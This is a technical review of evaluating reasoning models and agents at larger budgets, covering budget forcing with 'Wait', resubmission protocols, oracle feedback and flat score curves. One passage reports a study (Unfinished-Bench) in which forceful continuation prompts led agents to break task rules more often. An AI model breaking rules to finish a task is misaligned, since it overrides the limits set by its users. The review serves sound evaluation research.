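Inserting "Wait" doesn't remove the problem if the software also cuts the model off. Tarunokusumo and Cunha (2025), in *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model between 1 and 16 reasoning steps of 256 tokens each on grade-school mathematics, with "Wait" between steps. The version they had fine-tuned on long reasoning scored 32% with one step, 62% with sixteen, and 67% when it was left to reason without interruption. The rise from 32% to 62% shows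 the model recovering from interruptions. Even with sixteen steps, it used fewer tokens than it did uninterrupted (4,128 against 5,158), and 85% of its responses at that setting were incomplete.

### Repeated and oscillating answers

Wu then tested the lengthening half separately, letting each model finish and then adding "Wait" up to twice. These are averages over three runs of AIME 2024, or two for DeepSeek-V3:

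| Model | Accuracy with 0, 1 and 2 "Waits" | Answers changed by first | Answers changed by second | Second response identical to first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1-distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8%, 77.8%, 77.8% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3%, 30.0%, 30.0% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3%, 14.4%, 15.6% | 14.4% | 12.2% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6%, 16.7%, 18.9% | 30.0% | 18.0% | 1.1% |

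The last column compares the text written after each of the two "Waits" and counts only exact matches, so it understates repetition. The strongest model, r1-distill, changed one of 90 answers after the first "Wait" and two after the second. Responses often opened with a phrase such as "Let's re-check this" and then repeated the earlier solution. The largest gain, for Qwen2.5-72B, was three more correct answers out of 90.

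Wu used the published outputs for s1, with up to seven "Waits". Most answers never changed, but a few switched back and forth. For example, the model solved one problem but not another with one "Wait", and the reverse with two. Accuracy rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth. An evaluator who picks the best stopping point for each problem is using the answer key, which is a form of oracle feedback.

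Two of the remedies that Muennighoff and colleagues proposed didn't work. At temperatures close to 2, the models repeated themselves less, but accuracy fell to almost zero for the two Qwen chat models. A penalty on repeated words had little effect, because the models repeated whole responses.

Wu's results for models other than s1 are weaker evidence about budget forcing than they appear. Wu added "Wait" after the finished response and sent the whole conversation back to the model, so r1-distill had already stated an answer. A model may be more likely to repeat itself when asked to continue after answering than when a marker is deleted in the middle of its reasoning.

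### Which models and tasks gain

Ringel and colleagues provide the most careful measurements. They replaced the marker itself during generation and sampled many responses per question, from 6 on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) to 64 on AIME. They tested three models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the reasoning of its larger R1 model. Each cell gives accuracy without forcing and then with up to three "Waits", under the 9,216-token maximum:

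| Task | Qwen-1.5B | Qwen-7B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1%, 80.1% | 88.8%, 91.7% | 78.4%, 84.9% |
| MATH-500 | 79.9%, 81.2% | 89.4%, 92.2% | 79.6%, 86.0% |
| Logic and common sense (BIG-Bench Hard) | 45.7%, 47.6% | 71.1%, 73.9% | 79.7%, 82.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 23.9%, 23.9% | 46.1%, 47.2% | 35.7%, 38.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3%, 23.5% | 36.4%, 36.8% | 29.3%, 30.3% |

The gains on the first three tasks are much larger than the sampling error, which is mostly between 0.2 and 0.7 points per score. On AIME, only Llama-8B's gain on the 2024 test is clearly larger than the sampling error.

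Extra reasoning helped least on the hardest problems, those from AIME. Ringel and colleagues attribute this to the problems' difficulty, but the token maximum is a simpler explanation. The maximum was 8,192 tokens, and Qwen-1.5B's average AIME response was already about that long, so in many runs the model never tried to stop and the software had nothing to block. On GSM8K it used around 1,000 tokens, which left plenty of room for more reasoning. The AIME results are therefore weak evidence on whether these models would benefit from reasoning past a voluntary stop on hard problems.

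The grading method can reverse the result. Adding "Wait" lowered Qwen-1.5B's GSM8K score from 66.0% to 62.9% when only answers in the required format counted, but raised it from 78.1% to 80.1% when a second model also checked answers in other formats. Runs with "Wait" produced fewer answers in the required format.

The choice of string matters more than s1's comparison suggested. Ringel and colleagues added a new token to each model's vocabulary and used reinforcement learning to tune only that token's internal representation. Inserting this token instead of "Wait" raised Llama-8B's GSM8K score from 84.9% to 93.8%. The instruction "Critique your previous step and try again" lowered Qwen-1.5B's score by two points. A model that gains nothing from "Wait" may therefore still benefit from more reasoning if a different string prompts it. But in most cases where "Wait" had failed, the learned token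 showed no significant advantage.

The effect also varied in other tests. In *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, an ICLR 2026 blog post, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul re-examined budget forcing across model families, in models without reasoning training, and with other keywords. They report that it helped in some cases but not in others. Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *Thinking Long, but Short* that forcing can raise accuracy at first, but that accuracy falls and models become unstable as the reasoning gets longer. They propose a different way of storing earlier reasoning, which they report keeps accuracy stable over many more forced continuations.

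### Models trained with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to stop early. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics problems with a cap of about 4,000 tokens per response, giving no reward to responses that reached the cap without an answer. At that limit, the trained model scored 34.8 points higher on AIME than the original. At a limit of 64,000 tokens, it scored 30.2 points lower than the original and averaged about 5,000 tokens per response, compared with the original's 27,300.

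This is a good case for budget forcing, because the original model clearly could use more reasoning. The team removed the trained model's end-of-reasoning marker and final answer, appended "Wait" and let it continue, up to four times, which added about 2,600 tokens per response. With 64,000 tokens allowed, accuracy didn't change on AIME but rose by 2.7 points on GPQA Diamond and 5.0 on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark.

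Zavidnyi and colleagues infer that the training compressed the model's reasoning rather than only teaching it to stop early. The AIME result supports this only in part. Four "Waits" raised the average to roughly 7,600 tokens, less than a third of what the original model used, so the experiment didn't test what the trained model would do with 27,000 tokens. It showed that a few "Waits" can't undo this kind of training.

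When the team counted only the first 4,000 tokens, the same intervention lowered accuracy by 36.1 points on AIME and 51.0 on GPQA Diamond. These losses probably come from forced runs that passed the limit before giving an answer, and they don't show that the extra reasoning was harmful.

*SkillFactory* (2025) compared a model trained only with reinforcement learning, one trained to imitate R1, and one trained on its own rearranged attempts before reinforcement learning. Each could reason for up to 4,096 tokens, and the software then appended a trigger phrase and allowed up to 8,192 in total. These are the changes in score, in percentage points:

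| Task | Reinforcement learning only | Imitating R1 | SkillFactory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | +1.2 | +4.7 | +5.3 |
| Acronym | −2.3 | +1.9 | −0.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | +0.1 | +1.3 | −1.0 |
| GSM8K | +0.5 | −1.7 | −1.6 |

Blocking the stop had the smallest effect on the model trained only with reinforcement learning on three of the four tasks. Some of the improvement came from runs that were stuck in a loop until the inserted phrase broke it, so not all of the improvement is evidence that longer reasoning helps.

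Some of these models may respond weakly to "Wait" because the word means little to them. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on its own rarely leads a model to use the word. Open-Reasoner-Zero, for example, improved from 10.8% to 91.4% on MATH-500 but wrote "wait" only 4 times in 2.4 million tokens. Models usually pick up the habit from training on other models' reasoning.

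A model can also continue past its usual length without "Wait". Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 finishes nearly all its reasoning within 16,000 tokens. In *Reasoning Cache* (2026), the model summarised each attempt and started the next one from the summary, for 12 rounds. Token use grew in proportion to the budget, and accuracy on a November 2025 mathematics competition rose from 39.8% to 56.7%. The method also solved some problems on which 256 independent attempts had all failed, so the gain didn't come only from having more tries.

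### When more reasoning replaces correct answers

A forced continuation can correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one. On the same $N$ problems, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta A = \frac{\text{wrong-to-right changes} - \text{right-to-wrong changes}}{N},$$

so a flat score can hide many changes. With their learned token and up to three continuations, Ringel and colleagues found that Qwen-1.5B gained about 9% of AIME 2024 answers and lost about 9%. On GSM8K it gained 7% and lost 2%. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between samples.

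In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tracked answers on 60 AIME problems while raising the budget from 500 to 16,000 tokens in steps of 500. They report that harmful answer changes outnumbered helpful ones once the budget reached about 7,000 tokens for a 32-billion-parameter R1 model and about 5,000 for s1.

Those thresholds are unreliable. From 8,000 tokens upwards, the study counts 43 helpful and 61 harmful changes for the R1 model. By the formula above, accuracy should have fallen by 30 points between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, but reported accuracy rose from 53.8% to 54.9%, so the counts must measure something other than what the paper describes. The accuracy figures support a milder conclusion, since both models peaked at 12,000 tokens and then lost one or two points, or about one of the 60 problems at most.

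Left alone, the R1 model wrote more than 8,000 tokens on 312 of 560 AIME and MATH-500 problems. At a budget of 7,000 tokens, the software was therefore cutting most runs short, so that threshold also isn't where forced reasoning begins.

The study's review of 80 harmful changes is more useful. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it. In 16, it tried another method and made a mistake. In the other 10, its reasoning became repetitive or unfocused.

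### Running a forced test

In the cleanest design, the evaluator first runs the model several times on each problem, lets it stop on its own, and saves the reasoning up to that point. The evaluator then continues each saved text with the stop blocked. Each forced run shares its opening with an unforced run, so most differences between their answers come from the added reasoning. Some answers would change even without it, and the evaluator can measure how often by regenerating the answer from the saved reasoning without extending it.

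Small benchmarks need many samples per problem. Ringel and colleagues used 64 for each AIME problem, and their standard errors were mostly between 0.5 and 0.9 points. With errors of that size, a difference between independent forced and unforced runs has to be about two points to stand out from sampling noise. Sampling the same 30 problems more often can't show that a gain would carry over to others, so beyond 64 samples per problem, adding problems usually helps more than adding samples.

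When blocking a stop, the evaluator should at least try adding no text, adding "Wait", and adding a phrase the model often uses when it changes course in its reasoning. An evaluator who wants to report the best string or the best number of blocked stops should choose it on separate problems. The maximum reasoning length has to be well above the model's natural length on the hardest tasks. The log should record how many stops the software blocked in each run, because a run with none is unforced, however it is labeled.

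For each number of blocked stops, the evaluator should count how many answers changed from wrong to right, from right to wrong, and from one wrong answer to another, and how many stayed the same. Checking the first two counts against the change in accuracy takes a minute and would have exposed the inconsistency in Zhou and colleagues' figures.

A loop detector can search each continuation for long passages that already appear in the earlier reasoning. Repeated text uses more of the budget without adding new work, so the evaluator should report what share of the added tokens is repeated. The evaluator should also separately count runs that were looping before the intervention, since a gain in those runs may come only from breaking the loop.

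Evaluations should report the forced and unforced scores together, with the average reasoning tokens for each, and use the same grader for both. A third score, from using the same number of tokens on independent attempts and taking the most common answer, shows whether forcing is a good use of the extra tokens. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), independent attempts with a budget of 16,000 tokens were up to 22% more accurate than extending a single line of reasoning.

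## Keeping an agent at work after its first answer

Budget forcing doesn't work on closed models, but an evaluator can keep an agent working after it submits an answer, whatever the model. The scaffold controls what happens after each call, so it can save the answer, send a continuation prompt and let the agent carry on with its tools and history in place. This usually raises the score of the best answer in the run, but a user who can't tell which answer is best may see much less of that gain.

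Ordinary evaluation software stops the agent sooner. AISI's *ReAct Agent*, which documents the basic agent in the institute's Inspect software, describes a loop that runs until the model calls a submit tool. By default, the model gets one attempt.

AISI's *inspect ai.agent* lists two settings that affect whether an agent keeps working. `on_continue` sets the message for an agent that stops calling tools, so it doesn't reopen a run after a submission. `attempts` lets the agent try again after a submission, but only if the software scores the answer as wrong. Raising `attempts` therefore also gives the agent oracle feedback.

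### AISI's resubmission protocol

McFadyen and colleagues tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model attempted every task ten times, five without feedback and five with oracle feedback. A run went as follows:

1. The agent received a total allowance of 5 million tokens on Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions), 10 million on FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), TerminalBench (command-line tasks) and HealthBench, or 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software).
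2. Whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised its earlier turns and the scaffold replaced them with the summary. This let the run continue beyond the model's context window.
3. After each submission without feedback, the scaffold replied "Your answer has been saved", whether the answer was right or wrong. With oracle feedback, it told the agent that the answer was wrong, or how many points it had earned on HealthBench. A fully correct answer ended the run.
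4. The scaffold then sent a continuation prompt. It asked the agent to consider whether its approach was likely to be correct, and either to refine its answer or to try something substantially different.
5. The run ended when the agent used up its tokens, made 999 submissions or triggered a repetition guard.

If the agent's last three or more turns contained only submissions, the guard used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the answers were equivalent, and the scaffold ended the run if they were. On FrontierMath, the guard also counted submissions with other work between them.

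Without feedback, an agent that was satisfied with its answer had no way to end the run except by repeating itself. Three equivalent submissions are therefore the closest thing this protocol has to a voluntary stop. Most runs ended that way:

| Benchmark | No feedback: repeated answer | No feedback: tokens used up | Oracle: correct | Oracle: repeated answer | Oracle: tokens used up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
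| FrontierMath | 94.2% | 5.8% | 64.7% | 30.3% | 5.0% |
| TerminalBench | 65.5% | 34.5% | 65.8% | 21.0% | 13.2% |
| HealthBench | 100.0% | 0.0% | none | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 92.1% | 7.9% | 68.7% | 31.0% | 0.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 98.1% | 1.9% | 49.5% | 46.2% | 4.2% |

So most runs used only part of their token allowance, even under a protocol designed to keep agents working. On every benchmark except TerminalBench, few runs reached the allowance, so a larger one would have made little difference. A different continuation prompt or a more tolerant guard might have made more.

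The guard is also easier to trigger on some benchmarks than on others. Agents had no tools on HealthBench or Humanity's Last Exam, so three quick replies could trigger it. On TerminalBench, a single command between two identical submissions restarted the count.

### The gain from first submission to best

Performance rose on all five benchmarks when McFadyen and colleagues counted the best submission instead of the first. The gains are in percentage points, and the last column gives the number of submissions that produced 90% of the gain.

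| Benchmark | Average gain | No feedback | Oracle feedback | Submissions for 90% (no feedback, oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 6.4 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3, 3 |
| TerminalBench | 10.4 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14, 5 |
| HealthBench | 14.2 | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3, 3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 14.4 | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4, 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.3 | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12, 13 |

For the HealthBench figure, the team counted a run as a success if it scored at least 0.38, the median, instead of using the benchmark's own scale. This is one reason resubmission can appear to add 14.2 points when raising the token budget from 16,000 to 10 million added only 0.3. The other reason is probably that most of the useful resubmissions came early enough to fit within the smaller budget.

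Oracle feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. The FrontierMath figures come from twelve problems. On Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, newer models tended to gain less from resubmitting because they solved more tasks the first time. That trend is tentative because it is based on only six models, but it suggests that the figures overstate what current models would gain on the same tasks.

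### Best, first and last submission

All of these gains give a run credit if any of its submissions was correct. In ordinary use, nobody marks every version and keeps the best. The user gets the first answer, or the last one if something has kept the agent working. Let $F$, $L$ and $B$ be the success rates when the evaluator counts the first, last and best submission. Then

$$B - F = (L - F) + (B - L).$$

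The first term on the right is the improvement a user would receive. The second is the share of runs in which the agent found a correct answer and later replaced it with a wrong one. A cumulative curve based on $B$ can never fall, no matter how many correct answers agents discard.

McFadyen and colleagues rescored the no-feedback runs by first and by last submission. This lowered success rates on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then moved away from it. They report no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept their correct answers. This must refer to the last submission, because the first scored 12.7 points below the best. A user would therefore receive nearly all of that 12.7-point improvement. This is the study's best evidence that a continuation prompt alone can improve an agent's work.

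The HealthBench result is harder to interpret because the grader was noisy. GPT-4o-mini marked the answers, and the team checked a sample with two stronger models. Where those two agreed, GPT-4o-mini's scores had almost no average bias, but their differences from the stronger models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such noise cancels out, which is true of an average, but choosing the best of several scores favours answers that the grader marked too generously. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the best of three equally good answers would score about $0.85 \times 0.24 = 0.20$ too high. The real inflation is probably smaller, since errors on the same question tend to be correlated. Grading noise could account for some of the gain on HealthBench and some of the apparent regression afterwards.

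Agents can be good at keeping their best work when they have a way to measure it. Cole and colleagues graded the earlier submissions from OWE-Bench runs, in which agents could test their designs on example cases. On average, the final submission scored only 1.7 points below the best one in the same run. The gap was largest on aircraft design, where some agents kept working past their best design and submitted a worse one.

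### How oracle feedback rewards guessing

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being right each time it answers a question, and learns nothing from its mistakes. With 13 submissions, the chance that at least one is right is

$$1 - 0.95^{13} = 49\%.$$

Oracle feedback stops the run once the model submits the correct answer, so the last submission is right 49% of the time. Without that feedback, the model still answers correctly 5% of the time, because it has to recognise the right answer itself, which is the hard part.

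The results on Humanity's Last Exam look partly like the product of repeated guessing. The published gains and ratios imply that about 24% of first submissions were correct, both with and without oracle feedback. The best submission was correct in about 33% of runs without feedback and 50% with it. About half of the successes with feedback therefore came after the scaffold had marked at least one answer wrong. McFadyen and colleagues describe the search on this benchmark as mostly many short attempts. They had removed the multiple-choice questions to prevent guessing by elimination, but a model can also work through plausible short answers.

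Starting again from scratch helped about as much as feedback. Dividing 5 million tokens among ten separate runs, instead of using them all in one, raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer from 41.7% to 60.6%. The runs received no information about each other's failures, so having more tries seems to account for much of the benefit on this benchmark.

Lenient grading can't explain the gain. In the team's check, the grader, GPT-4o-mini, accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers. It also rejected 22 of 184 correct ones, so a few of the later successes may be correct answers that it first rejected and then accepted when the agent reworded them.

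Oracle feedback can lead an agent to guess, but it can also help it correct a mistake. An agent that learns its software patch has failed can look for the fault, and a mathematician would also want to know that a proof was wrong. Giving this feedback makes sense when the user would have the same information, as with a proof checker or a complete set of tests, but makes little sense for expert questions, where a user who could mark the answers wouldn't need the model. Independent attempts with the same number of tokens are a useful comparison here too. If counting a question as solved when any attempt is correct raises the score as much, the feedback has added little beyond the chance to try again.

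### One more hour, or two shorter runs

Cole and colleagues tested the effect of extra work without telling agents their scores. They took 192 finished runs by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on two four-hour tasks: designing concrete buildings, and arranging a program's functions so that it loads fewer memory pages. They then gave a new run of the same model one hour to improve each result.

| Model and task | Finished run | After one more hour |
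|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, buildings | 33.6% | 35.4% |
| Opus 5.5, page layout | 47.0% | 41.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, buildings | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, page layout | 81.9% | 84.8% |
| Average | 54.1% | 54.6% |

The average gain was half a point, with a 95% interval from −1.0 to 2.0. The extra hour improved 54% of the results and made 25% worse. Telling agents to compare every change with the original, and to keep the original if nothing was better, made them return it unchanged more often (18% of runs, up from 3%) but didn't raise the average score. In 80 of the 92 runs that ended worse under either instruction, the score on the example cases held steady or rose, so these agents had little sign that they were making their results worse.

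This tests handing over finished work. The new run received the earlier run's result but not its notes or history, and it started when returns were already falling. The original runs had gained about 9 points in their second quarter and 2 in their last. Opus gained far more on two other tasks when it knew from the start that it had more time.

A second experiment compared one full-length run with two half-length runs on five tasks, using the same two models. From each pair of half-length runs, the team submitted the one that scored better on the example cases, without using the hidden grades. The full-length run scored 5.7 points higher than the submitted half-length run (95% interval 4.2 to 7.2). One half-length run scored 9.7 points below a full-length run, and choosing between two recovered only 4.0 of those points. Choosing by the hidden grades would still have left the half-length runs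 3.4 points behind.

The long run's advantage was 13 points for extending a language model's context window and 7 to 8 points for building and aircraft design. The long run and the two shorter runs tied on page layout and on filling gaps in satellite images, and the shorter runs did not win on any task. The shorter runs had shorter stated limits, so agents could plan for them from the start, and total working time was similar in both arrangements. Splitting the time into more than two runs might give a different result.

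### What a stronger instruction can change

A forceful continuation prompt can make an agent break rules more often as well as work longer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, gave twelve open-weight models office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule. In one condition, the prompt told the agent to finish the task, and the scaffold sent up to six continuation prompts if the agent stopped early. The median number of tool calls rose from 22 to 41. When the rule was in an internal document, the share of runs that broke it rose from 32.2% to 43.6%.

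Half of the added violations, including violations of rules stated by the user, occurred before the agent received any continuation prompt, so the opening instruction was enough in those runs. Sending an automated notice whenever the agent stopped, without asking it to continue, had no significant effect in 23 of 24 comparisons, so the wording seems to matter more than the interruption.

Lee and colleagues designed all these tasks so that the right choice was to stop before finishing, and the rates would be lower in ordinary work. AISI also uses a milder prompt, inviting the agent to reconsider without demanding that it finish. But an evaluator who uses stronger wording should check that the extra successes didn't come from breaking the task's rules.

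### When to continue, restart or stop

Continuing the same run makes the most sense when the agent can check its own work and each attempt takes a lot of preparation. AISI finds that extra compute helps most where agents can run code or test an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. Software tasks fit this description, and agents kept the correct answers they reached on SWE-Bench Pro.

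Restarting suits tasks with short attempts and a reliable way to recognise success. McFadyen and colleagues calculated the total budget above which ten separate runs solved more tasks than one long run:

| Benchmark | Total tokens at which ten runs overtook one |
|---|---|
| HealthBench | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 9 to 10 million |
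| SWE-Bench Pro | 23 to 30 million |

Below these totals, each of the ten runs had too few tokens to get far. The newest models gained the least from restarting, and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long run on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, even at the full budget. Ten runs count as a success in this comparison if any one of them is correct, so a user who can't tell which answer is right would gain less from restarting.

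An evaluator deciding when to stop an agent can start with how often its answer changes. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) replayed about 6,000 runs by eight open-weight models on software problems and graded the intermediate patches. As with forced reasoning, harmful changes offset helpful ones, so the gain from continuing equals the share of answers that change multiplied by the net repair per change (the fraction of changes that fix a wrong patch minus the fraction that break a correct one). The paper measured the share of changed answers and the net repair from the moment the agent's own tests had passed twice on the same patch.

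With one scaffold, Qwen3.6-27B later changed its patch in 40% of those runs, with a net repair of 0.08, so continuing added about 3 points across those runs. With a simpler scaffold, it changed its patch in 10%, with a net repair of 0.07, which added less than 1 point. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a net repair of −0.18, so its later changes broke more patches than they fixed. Measuring the share of answers that change requires no grading, and the gain can't exceed that share.

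Agents often used extra tokens without changing their answer. With the simpler scaffold, Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands after its tests first passed, which accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs. In at least 80% of them, it then submitted the patch it already had. In a replication, stopping after the second pass saved 23% of the total cost and lowered the success rate by 1.0 point, though the data don't rule out a loss of more than 2 points. Asking the agent whether to submit could not replace a stopping rule, because it agreed in only 6 to 7% of cases at its first passing test, although 61 to 72% of the patches it kept working on were already correct. Yang and colleagues ran these models with their reasoning mode off where possible, so reasoning models may be better at judging when to submit.

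For hard tasks with a clear success criterion, AISI suggests cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It falls as a larger budget produces the first successes, then rises when the extra tokens mostly prolong hopeless runs. Its lowest point is a sensible place for a paying user to stop, but it can be far too early for someone measuring what a model can do. AISI found that success on its cyber tasks grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget. If successes begin at budget $B_0$ and every run uses its full allowance, cost per success is proportional to

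$$\frac{B}{\ln(B/B_0)},$$

which is lowest at $B = 2.7B_0$. If the logarithmic trend continued to $50B_0$, the success rate there would be almost four times as high. Runs that finish early make larger budgets cheaper and move the lowest point to the right, but the success rate can still be climbing when it is reached.

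## What a flat score curve shows

When an evaluator keeps raising a budget, the score usually stops rising at some point. The scores alone don't show whether the model has reached the limit of its ability, left the extra budget unused, hit some other limit that ended its runs, made new mistakes that cancelled out its corrections, or had no way to find out that its answer was wrong.

### A procedure for reading a flat result

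The evaluator first has to know how large a gain could go undetected. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks once at each of two budgets and scores 60% both times. If the two sets of results are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so the evaluation could easily miss a true gain of 10 points. Using the same tasks at both budgets or repeating the runs usually reduces this error.

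Once the data rule out any gain worth having, four steps separate the possible causes:

1. Compare the used budget at the two ends of the flat stretch, task by task.
2. Count the runs that a limit ended, including limits on turns, steps and single calls.
3. Compare the answers at the two ends, and count how many went from wrong to right and from right to wrong.
4. Check whether the agent could have recovered from a wrong answer. It needs some way to notice the error, such as running code, and permission to submit again.

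The easiest way to misread a flat score curve is to skip checking whether the models reasoned more when allowed to. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) tested whether the effort level changes how closely models' reasoning costs match human ones. On arithmetic, the models wrote about the same number of tokens at low and high effort. According to the paper, a large shift in the match was therefore unlikely, so the lack of one is weak evidence about what longer reasoning would do.

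A run may end because it hits a limit other than the one the evaluator is varying. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 13.5% at low effort and 3.0% at high effort. Repetitive reasoning loops used up its steps, and it hit the 20-step cap in 91.9% of its failed rounds. The high-effort result is specific to a 20-step cap, and a higher cap might reverse it.

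Some answers change between any two runs, so the third step needs a baseline. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, 2026) stopped recorded reasoning at random points and generated eight answers from each. Correct answers turned wrong at later points more often than sampling noise could explain, but the excess averaged only about 1.2 percentage points. Most reversals in a small sweep are therefore probably noise.

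An agent may also make poor use of a chance to recover. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) builds on an earlier finding that people spent up to 13 times as long on hard spatial puzzles as on easy ones, while models hardly increased their token use. Letting models move one step at a time raised their token use up to fivefold, and letting them backtrack raised it up to tenfold. But they mostly backtracked to shorten their paths, not to explore alternatives.

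The combinations permit different conclusions:

| Used budget | Runs cut off at the larger budget | Answers | Chance to recover | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly rose | Few | Any | Any | Raising this setting alone doesn't raise the score. The effect of longer reasoning is unknown. |
| Hardly rose | Many | Any | Any | Another limit is ending the runs. The score is a lower bound until someone raises that limit. |
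| Rose | Many | Any | Any | The score is a lower bound, because unfinished runs might still succeed. |
| Rose | Few | Few changed | No | The model keeps its answers when nothing contradicts them. Tools or feedback might change that. |
| Rose | Few | Few changed | Yes | More work of the same kind is unlikely to help at nearby budgets. |
| Rose | Few | Many changed, with gains and losses about equal | No | The model reaches right answers but can't tell which they are. A way to check them might raise the score. |
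| Rose | Few | Many changed, with gains and losses about equal | Yes | The model's own checks are too weak. Better checks are more promising than a larger budget. |

Only the fifth row comes close to what people usually mean by a plateau, and even that conclusion holds only for one model, one set of tasks and one scaffold. If the model already solves nearly every task, a flat curve mainly shows that the tasks are too easy.

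### AISI's curve and its plateau measure

McFadyen and colleagues get a whole curve from runs at a single large allowance. For run $i$, let $s_i$ be the credited score, which is 1 if any submission was correct and 0 otherwise, and let $\kappa_i$ be the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. The curve for one run and the average over $N$ runs are

$$S_i(t) = s_i\,\mathbb{1}(\kappa_i \le t), \qquad y(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i S_i(t).$$

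The value at 2 million tokens is the score the same runs would have earned if a cap had stopped them there. It is a fair substitute for a real 2-million-token test only if the agent would have worked the same way under the smaller cap, and Claude Opus 5.5 did not when it knew its time limit. Because the curve counts the best submission so far, it can level off but never fall.

To decide whether a curve has levelled off, the team measures its slope over the last doubling of tokens:

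$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a score rises from 60.0% at half the cap to 60.2% at the cap, then $g_{\text{cap}} = 0.2/0.301 = 0.66$. The team calls growth below 1 point per tenfold increase "weak" and treats the curve as having plateaued, a threshold it describes as a convention.

The convention is so strict that one lucky run can decide whether a model "plateaus." With 100 tasks and five runs of each, 0.2 points is one run out of 500. A second late success would make the slope 1.33, and the curve would count as still rising. On FrontierMath, with 12 tasks and 60 runs for each model and feedback condition, a single late success gives a slope of 5.5, so a curve counts as flat only if no run first succeeded in the second half of the allowance.

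A more serious problem is that the curve has to go flat wherever most runs have already ended. Let $a$ be the share of runs that are still working after half the cap without a success, and let $h$ be the fraction of those that succeed before the cap. Then

$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{100\,a\,h}{0.301}.$$

If 2% of runs are still working and a tenth of those succeed, the slope is 0.66, which counts as weak. If half are still working and a tenth of those succeed, the slope is 16.6, even though the extra tokens were equally productive for the runs that used them. If fewer than 0.3% of runs are still working, the slope must be below 1, whatever the model could have done with more time.

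This probably explains part of the pattern across AISI's benchmarks. On HealthBench, no run without feedback used up its allowance of 10 million tokens, and all six models' scores had plateaued by 16,000 tokens. On TerminalBench, about a third of runs without feedback used up the allowance, and it was the only one of the five main benchmarks on which every model was still improving at the cap. Agents may also have had more useful work to do on TerminalBench, and the curves can't separate the two explanations. Calculating $h$ would help, because it measures the success of the runs that continued. When only a few runs continue, though, $h$ is too noisy to use, and the evaluator has to find a way to keep more of them working.

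Models with very different levels of ability can also have flat curves. On The Last Ones, a simulated cyber attack with 32 milestones, the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both levelled off within 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet was stuck because its ability was near the bottom of the range the task requires, while Mythos had already completed most of the milestones.

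A flat stretch may even come from a gap in the lengths of a benchmark's tasks. AISI finds that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need: thousands for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues add in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the tokens needed to solve any one task vary little, on a logarithmic scale, from run to run. Each task therefore goes from unsolved to solved over a fairly narrow range of budgets, and a smooth benchmark curve is the sum of many such steps. If a benchmark has plenty of one-hour tasks, a few that take a week and nothing between them, its curve will go flat after the one-hour tasks and might rise again at a much larger budget.

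### Why AISI's blog and paper seem to disagree

AISI's blog post reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two coding benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, by about 25%. In the paper behind the post, larger budgets add 1.3 points on TerminalBench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro. Both results are correct, and they differ because they start from different budgets.

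McFadyen and colleagues converted the limits used in published evaluations of these benchmarks to tokens. The limits ranged from 0.9 to 7.3 million for TerminalBench and from 0.5 to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. The paper counts only the score gain beyond the upper end of each range. The blog counts gains from 1 million tokens, near the lower end, so it includes most of the increase.

| Comparison | From | To | Gain | Points per tenfold increase |
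|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog, both benchmarks | 1 million | 10 million | about 25% | up to 25 |
| Paper, TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 9.2 |
| Paper, SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 1.0 |

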